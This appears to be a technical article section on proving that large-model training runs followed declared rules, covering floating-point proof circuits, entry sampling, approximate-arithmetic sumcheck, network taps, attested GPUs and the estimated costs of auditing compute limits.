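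Other operations are rarer, so their constraint counts matter less. An FP32 division or square root takes an estimated 200 or so constraints, an exponential or logarithm about 250, and a BF16 activation function only about 15. BF16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so a table can list the output for every input. The lookup is exact as long as the entries match what the GPU's program returns. FP32 exponentials are harder to match because the GPU only approximates them.

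### Tensor cores add differently

This circuit adds one product at a time and rounds to nearest even after each addition. Measurements show that tensor cores instead add a group of products at once and truncate the bits that don't fit. This difference is enough to make an honest trainer's proof fail.

The earlier example, with the products 1, −1 and a small number, shows how. The table compares the possible results of adding them one at a time, in any order, with the results from two tensor cores.

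| Small number | One at a time, rounding to nearest even | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ or 2⁻²³ | 2⁻²⁴ | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ |
| 1.5 × 2⁻²⁵ | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁴ or 0 | 0 | 2⁻²⁵ |

In the first row, no order of addition gives the A100's result, so a trainer who committed to the A100's true output would have no values that satisfy the equations. The H100 keeps one more binary place, so some order of addition gives its result in the first row, but none does in the second.

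To fix this, the circuit has to treat each group of products as one operation. On an A100, a group is eight products and the running total. The circuit would multiply the eight pairs of mantissas exactly, without shifting the results back into standard form. The trainer would name the largest exponent in the group, and the equations would check that no exponent exceeds it and at least one equals it. The circuit would then express all nine numbers in units 24 binary places below that exponent, dropping any smaller bits. It would add the resulting whole numbers and truncate the total to FP32.

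Truncation needs only a different range check. The remainder must be at least 0 and less than one unit, while rounding to nearest allows up to half a unit in either direction. In the first row of the table, the largest exponent is 0 and the unit is 2⁻²⁴. The three products become 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1 units, with half a unit left over from the last. The sum is 1 unit, or 2⁻²⁴, as on the A100.

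Such a circuit wouldn't necessarily need more constraints. It would convert a total to FP32 once per group instead of once per product, and it wouldn't need the rule for ties. But it would have to find the largest exponent and handle special cases such as the lower limit on exponents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give no constraint count for such a circuit.

They recognise the problem. Their format for declaring a training run has fields for the rounding rule, the accumulation order and the hardware, and they list as an open problem that the H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 each need a circuit built by hand. They would like software to generate the circuit from a short description of the chip. The published models of NVIDIA and AMD chips already contain much of what such a description needs. A dot product of 16,384 terms on an H100 consists of 1,024 groups of 16, and the proof would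 also have to combine these groups in the same order as the library does. Yang and colleagues' descriptors record that order for cuBLAS.

### Checking a random sample of entries

Even at 90 constraints per multiply-add, proving every entry of a large matrix product is impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one matrix multiplication in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, with 2,048 tokens and inner and outer dimensions of 16,384, requires about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. At a million constraints per second, the speed they assume for one GPU, the proof would take about 19 months.

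They therefore propose spot checks. The trainer commits to the whole output, and the proof covers only the dot products for entries that the auditor picks at random. With 4,605 samples, the probability of missing errors in 1% of the entries is about 10⁻²⁰. The proof for this multiplication would then take one GPU about two hours.

| Share of wrong entries | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all | Samples needed for a 10⁻²⁰ chance |
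|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 437 |
| 1% | About 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 63% | About 460,000 |

Training on different data, or with a different model, would change nearly every entry in the gradient, so a handful of sampled entries would expose it. Sampling would probably miss a small, targeted change. The gradient for a weight matrix of this size has about 268 million entries, and a trainer who altered 1,000 of them would escape a sample of 4,605 about 98% of the time. Freivalds' check on exact numbers would almost certainly catch a single altered entry, so an auditor who can't use it loses security as well as speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their protection against changes to less than 1% of entries as "a defense-in-depth argument, not a hard theorem".

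The sample is smaller for attention. A fused attention program never writes its intermediate scores to memory, so the trainer can't commit to them, and the proof has to recompute a token's attention over the whole sequence to check one output. The design samples 500 outputs. If 1% of the outputs were wrong, a sample of that size would miss all the errors about 0.7% of the time.

The mismatch with tensor cores is just as serious under sampling, because every sampled entry has to match. Programs usually round the finished FP32 total to BF16, which hides most small differences because neighbouring BF16 numbers are 65,536 FP32 steps apart. But if the circuit's total typically differs from the tensor core's by ten FP32 steps, the BF16 results disagree for about one entry in 6,500. An honest trainer would then fail about half of the checks that sample 4,605 entries, and a full training step contains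 hundreds of matrix multiplications.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Another approach changes the proof system to accept approximate numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2026) does this for sumcheck, the protocol that many fixed-point systems use to verify dot products. The trainer claims that a polynomial g in v variables sums to H over all 2ᵛ ways of setting each variable to zero or one. For a dot product of 2ᵛ terms, g has degree d = 2 in each variable.

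The protocol runs for v rounds, as before. In round k, the trainer sends a polynomial pₖ, which should agree with the previous one at the auditor's last random challenge r. The auditor used to require exact agreement and now accepts a small difference:

|pₖ₋₁(r) − pₖ(0) − pₖ(1)| ≤ δ / 2ᵏ⁻¹

Bitan and colleagues prove that if H is wrong by more than Δ, the auditor accepts it with probability at most

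vd/|S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here |S| is the number of possible challenges in each round. The constant c is about 2d if the challenges are complex numbers on the unit circle and about 3d if they are real numbers. Complex challenges give the better bound, even for real data.

The first term also appears in ordinary sumcheck. The second arises because approximate arithmetic allows a new kind of cheating. In exact arithmetic, a false polynomial evaluated at a random point gives a wrong value or, rarely, the right one. In approximate arithmetic, the value can also be slightly less wrong, so a cheater can try to shrink a large error a little in each round until it falls below the tolerance. The proof uses the Remez inequality to limit this. A low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere on the circle can be small on only a limited part of it, so a random challenge seldom shrinks the error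 much.

The drawback is a loss of precision. For a dot product of about a billion terms, Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ for the auditor to catch a false claim at least half the time. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 2⁻³⁰ raises that factor to 2²²⁷. For a dot product of 16,384 terms, the formula still gives a factor of about 2⁶⁷ for catching a false claim half the time.

These factors rule out applying the theorem directly to GPU results. The guarantee for honest trainers covers only claims within δ of the exact sum. If δ is large enough to cover a native FP32 result with an error of, say, 10⁻⁷, then Δ is about 10¹³, which is too large for the theorem to be useful. The trainer would instead have to recompute the sum at much higher precision, prove that result, and let the auditor compare it with the GPU's record under an ordinary tolerance.

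Proofs without a live auditor need even more digits. Proof systems commonly replace the auditor's challenges with hashes of the trainer's messages, which lets a cheater retry each round until a favourable challenge comes up. What matters then is the chance of success in a single round, which is at most

d/|S| + 2 × (δ/Δ)^(1/(vd))

Reducing the second term to 2⁻⁴⁰ for 16,384 terms would require Δ/δ to be about 2¹¹⁴⁸. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that comes close to their bound, so a better analysis won't remove the problem. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would remove it without requiring extra precision in each copy. They also leave open how to commit to approximate polynomials, which a complete proof system would need to do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless consider this approach the most promising replacement for sampling.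 They estimate that a shortcut for floating-point matrix products would reduce the computation their proofs require by a factor of 10 to 100.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single sums to whole floating-point computations. Its subtitle, *Interactive Proofs for Wizards*, refers to a 2008 protocol "for muggles" by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR). The GKR protocol arranges a computation in layers of additions and multiplications. It reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and repeats this step until it reaches the inputs, which the auditor can check directly.

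The theorem uses two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. Let C(x) be the exact output and y the claimed one. The auditor always accepts an honest trainer if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀. If |y − C(x)| > Δ, any trainer passes with probability at most ε, however much computing power it has. The theorem gives no guarantee for errors between the thresholds. The error bounds hold on the unit circle, so Das and colleagues had to keep all the random points there. The original GKR protocol moves off the circle when it merges two claims into one. They also chose the tolerances by working backwards from the inputs, so that a large error in the output stays detectable through every layer.

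The gap between the thresholds depends on the size of the computation. For L layers, S operations and values no larger than B, the number of bits by which Δ exceeds Δ₀ grows at most in proportion to

L × log S × log(L log S / ε) + L × log B

For 100 layers and a trillion operations, the first part alone is about 50,000, before any constant factor. A trainer can generate its messages in near-linear time, roughly S log S operations, and there is also a zero-knowledge version. The result is a theorem, and Das and colleagues do not present it as a working prover.

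Both theorems bound a result's distance from the exact mathematical answer. That is the right guarantee for a claim such as "this gradient is accurate to within Δ", and it avoids going through fixed-point arithmetic. It doesn't establish native execution, because a result can be close to the exact answer even if the trainer skipped the update, as with the earlier BF16 weight that stayed at 1.

### Prototypes for floating-point inference

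The working provers also accept a range of values, and they cover inference only. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, which works with IEEE double precision (64 bits). ZIP uses an existing method for proving IEEE arithmetic in linear layers and contributes a more efficient way to prove activation functions.

The server computes the activation in full double precision and passes that value to the next layer. It also evaluates a simple approximation, made of low-degree polynomials that each cover one interval of inputs, and proves that the two values agree within a small relative error. GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, needs a table of only 70 entries. The proof must also show that all the coefficients come from the same polynomial and that the secret input lies in the matching interval, because otherwise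 a cheater could mix pieces from different intervals. Each activation takes a few thousand constraints, up to a thousand times fewer than earlier methods would need for the same precision.

ZIP accepts any value inside the error band, so it doesn't prove that the server used the exact double-precision result. The number format is a bigger obstacle for an auditor of large training runs. Tensor cores follow IEEE 754 in double precision, but that format is far too slow for training large models. On Blackwell chips, 8-bit integer arithmetic is 112 times as fast, according to *EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026).

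FlashProve-Next, Song's system for checking chatbot services, handles the formats that companies use, including BF16 and FP8. The service runs normally and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. Afterwards, the provider commits to the record and proves a random sample of blocks. For each block, the proof computes a reference result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is close enough to it. The allowed difference comes from a rounding contract, a bound fixed in advance on the error that each type of operation may introduce. Because every reference starts from recorded values, rounding errors from earlier layers don't accumulate.

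The contracts let the system accept native results without modelling a tensor core bit by bit. In calibration tests with five models on a Blackwell GPU, none of 1.85 million matrix-multiplication blocks and none of 1.96 million rows from other operations fell outside its limit. With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate for matrix blocks is below about 1.6 in a million. If all 315 samples in a standard proof produced false alarms at that maximum rate, an honest provider might still fail once in 2,000 responses. Song's target of about one in a million therefore depends on the mathematical argument behind the contracts as well as on these tests.

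Proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a GPU. The proof was 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. Song has verified much of the security argument with the proof checker Lean, but has not yet completed the zero-knowledge proof for this faster version of the prover.

The guarantee is deliberately loose. By default, a provider passes with certainty if just under half of the computation, measured by cost, is wrong. Lower thresholds require more samples:

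| Share of wrong computation that still passes | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By the same formula, a threshold of 1% would take more than 20,000 samples. The sample counts are high partly because there is no live auditor, so Song assumes that a cheater can try up to 2⁶⁴ versions of a proof and keep one that passes.

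A loose threshold makes sense for a chatbot service, where the main worry is a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model for whole responses. Training audits also have to deal with small, deliberate changes, and Song's tests show how much a rounding tolerance can conceal. When the provider quantised all the matrix multiplications, only 68% of the computation fell outside the contracts at first. A stricter rule that judges connected operations together raised this to 100%. The problem was worse for attention, where a provider that knew which tokens barely mattered could ignore them and skip 34% to 55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, while the outputs stayed within the rounding error. Recording one more value per attention row lowered this to between 19% and 37%.

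In training, such hidden errors could accumulate across steps. FlashProve-Next also proves only that the provider has a record consistent with the declared model. Song says it doesn't prove which GPU did the work.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no one has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic. They regard this as the riskiest step in their plan. Their first target is a million-parameter transformer whose proven gradients match the GPU's bit for bit.

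### Avoiding the problem with exact integers

If the GPU computes in integers, its results and the proof's can agree exactly. Tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32-bit integers without rounding. Each product is at most 2¹⁴ in magnitude, so a dot product of up to 131,071 terms cannot overflow. The result therefore doesn't depend on the order of addition, and the same proof works for an A100, an H100 or an AMD chip.

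Freivalds' check then works. For 16,384 terms, every total lies within about 268 million of zero, which fits easily into a 31-bit field. A false product passes with a probability of about one in two billion. In the Llama multiplication above, the check takes about 340 million multiplications. The trainer must also prove how it rescaled each of the 33.6 million outputs to 8 bits. If that took 50 constraints per output, the total would be about 2 billion constraints, less than a third of the number needed to check 4,605 sampled floating-point entries, and the proof would cover the whole matrix.

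*Sable* (2026) shows that this is practical for inference. The system serves an integer version of a language model, and its GPU programs reproduce the reference calculation bit for bit, so the proof describes what actually ran. Like CertiSum, its attention program gets exact sums from floating-point tensor cores by keeping every partial sum below 2²⁴. When it generates text for 32 requests at once, it runs at 79% of the speed of an ordinary FP8 version. Part of the slowdown comes from attention and other exact operations, and part from an older matrix-multiplication program.

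Training may need more digits than 8-bit integers offer. EmuGEMM, a system by Lu and colleagues, provides them by combining several 8-bit multiplications. One of its methods cuts each number into slices, much like splitting 12.34 into 12 + 34/100. To multiply 12.34 by 56.78, it would compute 12 × 56 = 672 and 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, then add 672 + 2,840/100 = 700.40. It leaves out the smallest product, 34 × 78, so the result is slightly below the exact 700.6652. Each slice product is exact, and using more slices adds digits. With p slices, the method needs p(p + 1)/2 integer multiplications.

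At similar accuracy, EmuGEMM ran up to 1.4 times as fast as NVIDIA's TF32 format on Hopper and 1.7 times as fast on Blackwell. TF32 is a shortened form of FP32 that runs at about half the speed of BF16, so the emulation would still be somewhat slower than ordinary BF16 training. Lu and colleagues designed it for scientific computing and did not connect it to proofs, but a trainer could commit to the slices, prove each integer product with Freivalds' check, and then prove the final combination and rounding once per output. All the numbers in a row share a scale, so very small values lose digits if the row also contains a large one. This is a weakness for training because gradients often vary widely in size.

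OPEN-1B is evidence that training with 8-bit integer matrix multiplications is possible, though slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained fully in this format. Softmax, normalisation and the optimiser would probably stay in floating point, and a trainer could prove them with circuits of 200 to 250 constraints per operation. Unlike matrix multiplications, these steps don't run on tensor cores, so a circuit that rounds after every operation is much closer to what the chip does.

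## A design for proving a whole training run, and its estimated cost

Developers train frontier models in floating point, so a proof of one of today's runs would have to cover floating-point steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set out a design for such a proof in their June 2026 paper. The design combines their multiply-add circuit and entry sampling with a system of commitments, a device that monitors the network, and rules for challenging the trainer. Nobody has built it yet. The researchers expect a working version to take about 36 months to build and to make training 2% to 10% more expensive. For comparison, they cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

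### Commitments before and during training

The trainer first writes a training specification, a machine-readable description of one step. It lists the layers, number formats, rounding rule, accumulation order and GPU type, how the GPUs exchange data, and the random seed that determines the batches. The specification stays private. The trainer publishes only

h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights))

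where H is a hash function and ‖ joins its inputs together.

During training, the GPUs hash six matrices per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the output of attention. The trainer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, where each link includes the hash of the one before. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link, and the trainer can no longer change the record.

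Before training, the auditor also commits to a secret random seed that determines which steps, layers and entries it will check. It reveals the seed only after signing the record, because a trainer who knew the seed earlier could cheat wherever the auditor would not check. The commitment stops the auditor from switching seeds after seeing the record.

A trainer could still invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never happened. The design therefore adds a network tap, a device on the cables between machines that hashes the traffic as it passes. In the stronger version, the auditor owns and installs the tap. In the weaker version, a programmable network card in the trainer's own machines hashes the traffic and signs the hashes.

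The GPUs hash data with Poseidon, and the tap uses SHA-256. Poseidon takes about 75 constraints per call inside a proof, compared with about 7,500 for SHA-256, but it runs slowly on ordinary network hardware, which computes SHA-256 quickly.

### Proofs that the trainer has to produce

Before the main run, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full step on them from the committed starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. The trainer finds out which examples were picked only after publishing h, so it can't prepare the result in advance.

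This first proof doesn't show where the starting weights came from. A trainer could secretly train a model, commit to its weights as the "initial" ones, and leave that training out of the declaration. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of the weights' origin as a later upgrade.

After the auditor reveals the seed, the trainer must answer challenges about the selected steps. For each one, it loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and passes the intermediate results to a small checking program. That program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that proves that a program ran correctly. The checking program compares sampled values with the published roots and recomputes only the operations that the auditor selected. The proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can verify it in milliseconds.

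To answer a challenge, the trainer must still have the data. For Llama 3.1 405B, one snapshot of the BF16 weights takes 810 GB, so snapshots for the last 100 steps take 81 TB. Checking an update also requires the optimiser's state. Storing a master copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages, all in FP32, would bring the total to about 570 TB.

Storing every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes for the BF16 weights alone. The trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between, bit for bit. It could also divide the run into short windows, each with its own secret seed, and delete a window's data after answering the challenges about it. In either case, a trainer who can't open a sampled value fails the audit.

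### Following one challenged entry

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the checks with a two-layer network. Machine 1 holds the first weight matrix, multiplies the input by it, and applies ReLU. It sends the resulting activations to Machine 2, which holds the second matrix and later sends a gradient back. The tap monitors the cable between them.

Suppose the auditor picks one output entry of the first layer. Their example has 1,024 numbers in each row, but two are enough to show the steps. Let the input row be (1.5, 2) and the weight column (2.5, −0.5). The checking program then does the following:

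1. It hashes the private specification and compares the result with the published hash.
2. It checks that the row (1.5, 2) belongs to the committed input and the column (2.5, −0.5) to the committed weights.
3. It computes 1.5 × 2.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = 2.75 with the declared rounding, and checks that the committed output has 2.75 in that position.
4. It looks up ReLU of 2.75 in a table, gets 2.75, and checks this against the committed activations.
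5. It works out where this number should appear in the message to Machine 2. It opens that part of the message against the tap's root and checks that the two bytes there are the BF16 code for 2.75.

A trainer who hands over a false row fails at step 2, and one who committed to a wrong product fails at step 3. A trainer who invents activations fails at step 5, because they wouldn't match the data that crossed the cable.

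These checks don't verify the committed input. If the input is false, the auditor can find the error only by checking the operation that produced that input, so longer challenges cover several consecutive layers in one proof.

With 100 samples per layer, the example needs about 25 million constraints, which one GPU could prove in about 25 seconds at the speed the researchers assume. The two matrix products account for about 18 million of these and the comparison with the tap for 6 million. This total covers only the forward pass, and training would also require three matrix products in the backward pass.

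### From one matrix multiplication to a full step

The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B starts with 2,048 tokens and the matrix multiplication that produces the queries. An entry of the forward product is a sum of 16,384 terms, and so is an entry of the gradient that passes to the previous layer. An entry of the weight gradient is a sum over the 2,048 tokens. With 4,605 samples from each product and 90 constraints per multiply-add, the total is

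90 × 4,605 × (16,384 + 16,384 + 2,048) ≈ 14.4 billion constraints

The same calculation for the other parts gives the total for a layer.

| Part of the layer, forward and backward | Constraints (billions) |
|---|---|
| Query and output multiplications | 29 |
| Key and value multiplications | 16 |
| Three feed-forward multiplications | 89 |
| Attention, with 500 samples | about 50 |
| Activation function in the feed-forward part | about 26 |
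| Merkle paths | 0.04 |
| Total | about 210 |

The model has 126 layers, so a step takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. If each GPU proves a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs would finish the proof in about 7 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $14,000.

Sampling makes this possible, though it saves less work than the paper reports. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints without sampling, but the dimensions they list give about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ for the matrix multiplications. Sampling therefore reduces the work by a factor of roughly 8,500 instead of the reported 100,000. A complete proof of one step would still take the same GPUs seven years.

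### The estimate for a full batch

A large run processes far more than 2,048 tokens per step. The researchers put Llama's training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 15.6 trillion tokens by the Commission's formula. Their example audit has 100,000 steps, so each step would process about 156 million tokens. With a million steps, each would process about 16 million.

Most parts of the proof stay the same size as the batch grows. Each entry of the forward product is still a sum of 16,384 terms, and 4,605 samples give the same protection against errors in 1% of the entries. But the sums in the weight gradients include a term for every token, so they grow with the batch. Their share of the constraints rises from 3% at 2,048 tokens to 94% at a million. The table extends the researchers' formula to larger batches, with texts of the same length.

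| Tokens in the step | Constraints | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 7 hours | $14,000 |
| 1 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 days | $220,000 |
| 16 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 68 days | $3.3 million |
| 156 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 years | $32 million |

The audit plan includes ten full-step proofs, priced at $140,000 in total. With 16 million tokens per step, those ten proofs would cost about $33 million, a third of the assumed $100 million training cost.

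The trainer could avoid this by committing to a separate partial gradient for each group of 2,048 tokens. A proof could then cover one random group and the addition of the partial gradients, which would bring the time back to roughly 7 hours. But a step with 16 million tokens has about 7,800 groups, so nearly all of them would go unchecked. The trainer would also have to hash 405 billion extra numbers per group, which take up 810 GB in BF16, compared with 35 GB for the activations that the design already hashes.

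### Hashing the opened rows and columns

The figure for Merkle paths is also too low. It allows six paths per sample at 1,500 constraints each, which is about right for opening six small pieces of data. But checking a sampled forward entry requires a whole row of 16,384 inputs and a whole column of 16,384 weights, and the proof must hash all of them to connect them to the published roots.

Suppose each hash call takes in eight numbers. Hashing the row and the column then takes 4,096 calls, or about 307,000 constraints, compared with 1.47 million for the entry's arithmetic. For 2,048 tokens, the hashing adds about an hour to the proof of a step. That is manageable, but it requires trees in which each leaf holds an entire row or column. If every number had its own leaf and path, the paths would take more than 30 times as many constraints as the arithmetic, and the proof would take nearly a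 week.

The backward pass complicates the layout because it uses the rows of the weight matrix, while the forward pass uses the columns. For the inputs, the forward pass uses rows and the backward pass uses columns. A tree built from rows can't open a column efficiently, so the trainer would need two trees for many of the matrices, which could nearly double the hashing during training.

### Which figures come from measurements

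| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on Llama 7B with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Target for an optimised program |
| Storage for 100 steps | Under 0.1% of training cost | Calculated for BF16 weights only |
| Constraints per multiply-add | 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50–150 |
| Proving speed per GPU | 1 million constraints per second | Assumed from general zkVM benchmarks |
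| Training budget | $100 million | Published estimates of $60–120 million |

The 2% to 10% overhead is essentially the sum of the first two rows. The researchers' current hashing program adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would make the total 3.2% to 11.5%. The range applies to training that shards the weights across GPUs without tensor parallelism, and it excludes the price of the network taps.

The assumed proving speed looks plausible. Song's prover processed 1.47 billion cells in 450 seconds on a single GPU, or about 3.3 million per second. A cell is one number in the table the proof covers, and a constraint can involve several cells. But Song used a different proof system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that their own figure may be optimistic for floating-point circuits.

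Memory could become a limit before speed does. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total and fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The cost model for Llama doesn't include a memory estimate.

### What the random checks miss

A sampled audit can miss cheating at three levels. The auditor may pick no bad steps, pick a bad step but no bad layers, or pick a bad layer but no wrong entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add up these risks. Leaving out the small cryptographic terms, the chance that a false run passes is at most

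(1 − a)ᵏ + k × [(1 − b)ˡ + l × N × (1 − c)ˢ]

Here, a is the share of bad steps and k the number of steps sampled. Within a bad step, b is the share of bad layers and l the number of layers sampled. N is the number of matrix multiplications per layer, c the share of wrong entries in a bad multiplication, and s the number of entries sampled.

If 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor samples 1,000, the first term is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is the main risk as long as the auditor checks the sampled steps thoroughly. But if a bad step has only one bad layer out of 126 and the auditor samples ten layers per step, the second term is more than 900. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. Checking all 126 layers would solve this.

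Protection against a single bad step is much weaker. An auditor who samples k of T steps finds the bad one with probability k/T, which is 1% for 1,000 of 100,000 steps.

The strong guarantee also requires a much more expensive audit than the one the researchers propose. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, even at 2,048 tokens per step. The researchers' plan would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget, because most of its challenges are small.

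| Challenge | Number | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| Full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

This plan would almost certainly expose a trainer who falsified every operation in 1% of the steps. A subtler trainer could falsify just one matrix multiplication in each of those steps. Each step has about 2,600 matrix multiplications, so the 10,000 single-operation checks together would have only about a 4% chance of finding a false one. The full plan would have about a 17% chance of catching this trainer.

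The bound also assumes that the proof software works correctly. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes work on verifying parts of RISC Zero, the zkVM that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their reference. A mistake in a basic part, such as field multiplication or the Merkle check, can invalidate every proof without any visible sign, and more samples wouldn't help.

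### Enforcing a limit on computation

An auditor who only wants to enforce a compute limit can manage with far fewer checks. The trainer commits to a maximum at the start, and each step proof includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ the maximum

The program calculates f(t), the number of operations in step t, from the specification. To exceed the limit secretly, the trainer must use a larger model, more data or more steps than declared, and each is easy to detect. A wider model has larger weight matrices, so their Merkle trees have the wrong shape. A deeper model produces different gradients and more network traffic. Extra steps make the tap record more exchanges between machines than the published chain contains.

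For extra data, suppose the trainer uses α times as much as it declared. A share 1 − 1/α of the steps then involves undeclared examples, and Q random checks detect this with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to catch doubled data 99% of the time, and catching an extra 10% at the same rate takes 49. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compute audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. I find the audit the most convincing part of the design, because breaking a compute limit by a wide margin requires changes throughout the run. But the running total includes only the declared run, so it would miss any computation used to secretly pretrain the starting weights and any training on a second cluster.

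### A valid trace without the declared hardware

A correct proof shows that the trainer has a trace (a full set of intermediate values) that follows the declared rules, but not which machine computed it. Even a bit-exact match with an H100's results isn't evidence that an H100 computed them, since emulators can reproduce tensor core results on an ordinary processor.

Song accepts this limitation for chatbot services. Producing a valid trace afterwards costs at least as much as running the model honestly, so a provider can't save money that way. In a training audit, the worry is often that the trainer did extra work, and a valid trace of the declared run doesn't show whether the same GPUs did other work.

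The network tap narrows this gap by showing that the right data crossed the right cables during the run. A determined trainer might still get around it by computing the declared run on another cluster, recording all the messages, and replaying them through the monitored cables while the GPUs there train a different model. The tap's hashes would match. The trainer would pay for both runs, so this makes sense only if hiding the undeclared one is worth the expense.

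In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that the auditor can expose hidden work by filling the machines' free memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it at short notice. A machine that used this space for something else would have to fetch the data from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably tell the two apart on AI servers.

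*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols to verify that a data centre's work is split into separate compartments, without checking the arithmetic. Inference naturally splits this way but frontier training cannot, so a data centre that passes isn't training a frontier model. The check could cover clusters that a developer has declared inference-only, which have no training record to audit.

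### Network taps and attested GPUs

Training traffic is difficult to tap. Cankaya points out that an auditor of inference can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips and monitor only the links that carry requests and answers. For training, the boundary may have to surround the entire cluster, or the taps must handle gradients and checkpoints, which produce much heavier traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a tap that hashes at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, with an open design that anyone can inspect. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card reaches about 10 gigabytes per second.

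The auditor also has to match the bytes on the cable with the numbers in the trainer's matrices. NVIDIA's communication library has no fixed public message format, and the layout depends on the library's settings. When GPUs add gradients around a ring, the messages contain partial sums that don't appear in any committed matrix. The researchers suggest a modified library with a documented format, a software layer that copies each message in a standard form, or a special mode supported by NVIDIA.

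Even a perfect tap on these cables would miss the traffic inside a machine. That traffic usually includes the exchanges tensor parallelism requires in every layer, which run over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in the same machine.

An attested GPU, the GPU version of a trusted execution environment, signs statements about its software with a secret key built into the hardware. In principle, this ties a computation to a chip. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the auditor must trust the chip's maker and how it handles the keys. Current attested GPUs give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are generally unsuitable for large-scale training.

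Physical attacks are a serious concern because the trainer owns the building and the chips. A trainer who extracted a signing key could sign statements about work that no GPU had done. The workshop summary concludes that attestations from hardware in an adversary's data centre probably won't be enough on their own against a government. It describes outside measurements, such as power consumption, as harder to manipulate in some ways.

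| | Auditor's network tap | Attested network card | Attested GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Traffic between machines | Traffic between machines | Software loaded on the GPU |
| The auditor must trust | The tap and its physical protection | The card's maker and firmware | The GPU's maker and firmware |
| Main gap | Traffic inside a machine | Traffic inside a machine, and physical attacks | Physical attacks, and poor support for large runs |

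The weaker version of the design, which uses signed network cards, therefore shares some weaknesses with attested GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest it for early adopters and want auditor-owned taps wherever the adversary has large resources. They also hope attested GPUs could one day hash the traffic inside a machine, but NVIDIA's current technology lacks the interface and the speed for this.

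A tap creates a security risk for the trainer, who has to let a rival's device handle secret data. Cankaya proposes splitting the tap's output fibre so that the trainer receives a copy of everything the tap sends. The trainer can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

### What the design leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems, including faster deterministic attention and a circuit for each type of chip that matches how its tensor cores add. The most serious is proving a full backward pass in native arithmetic, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

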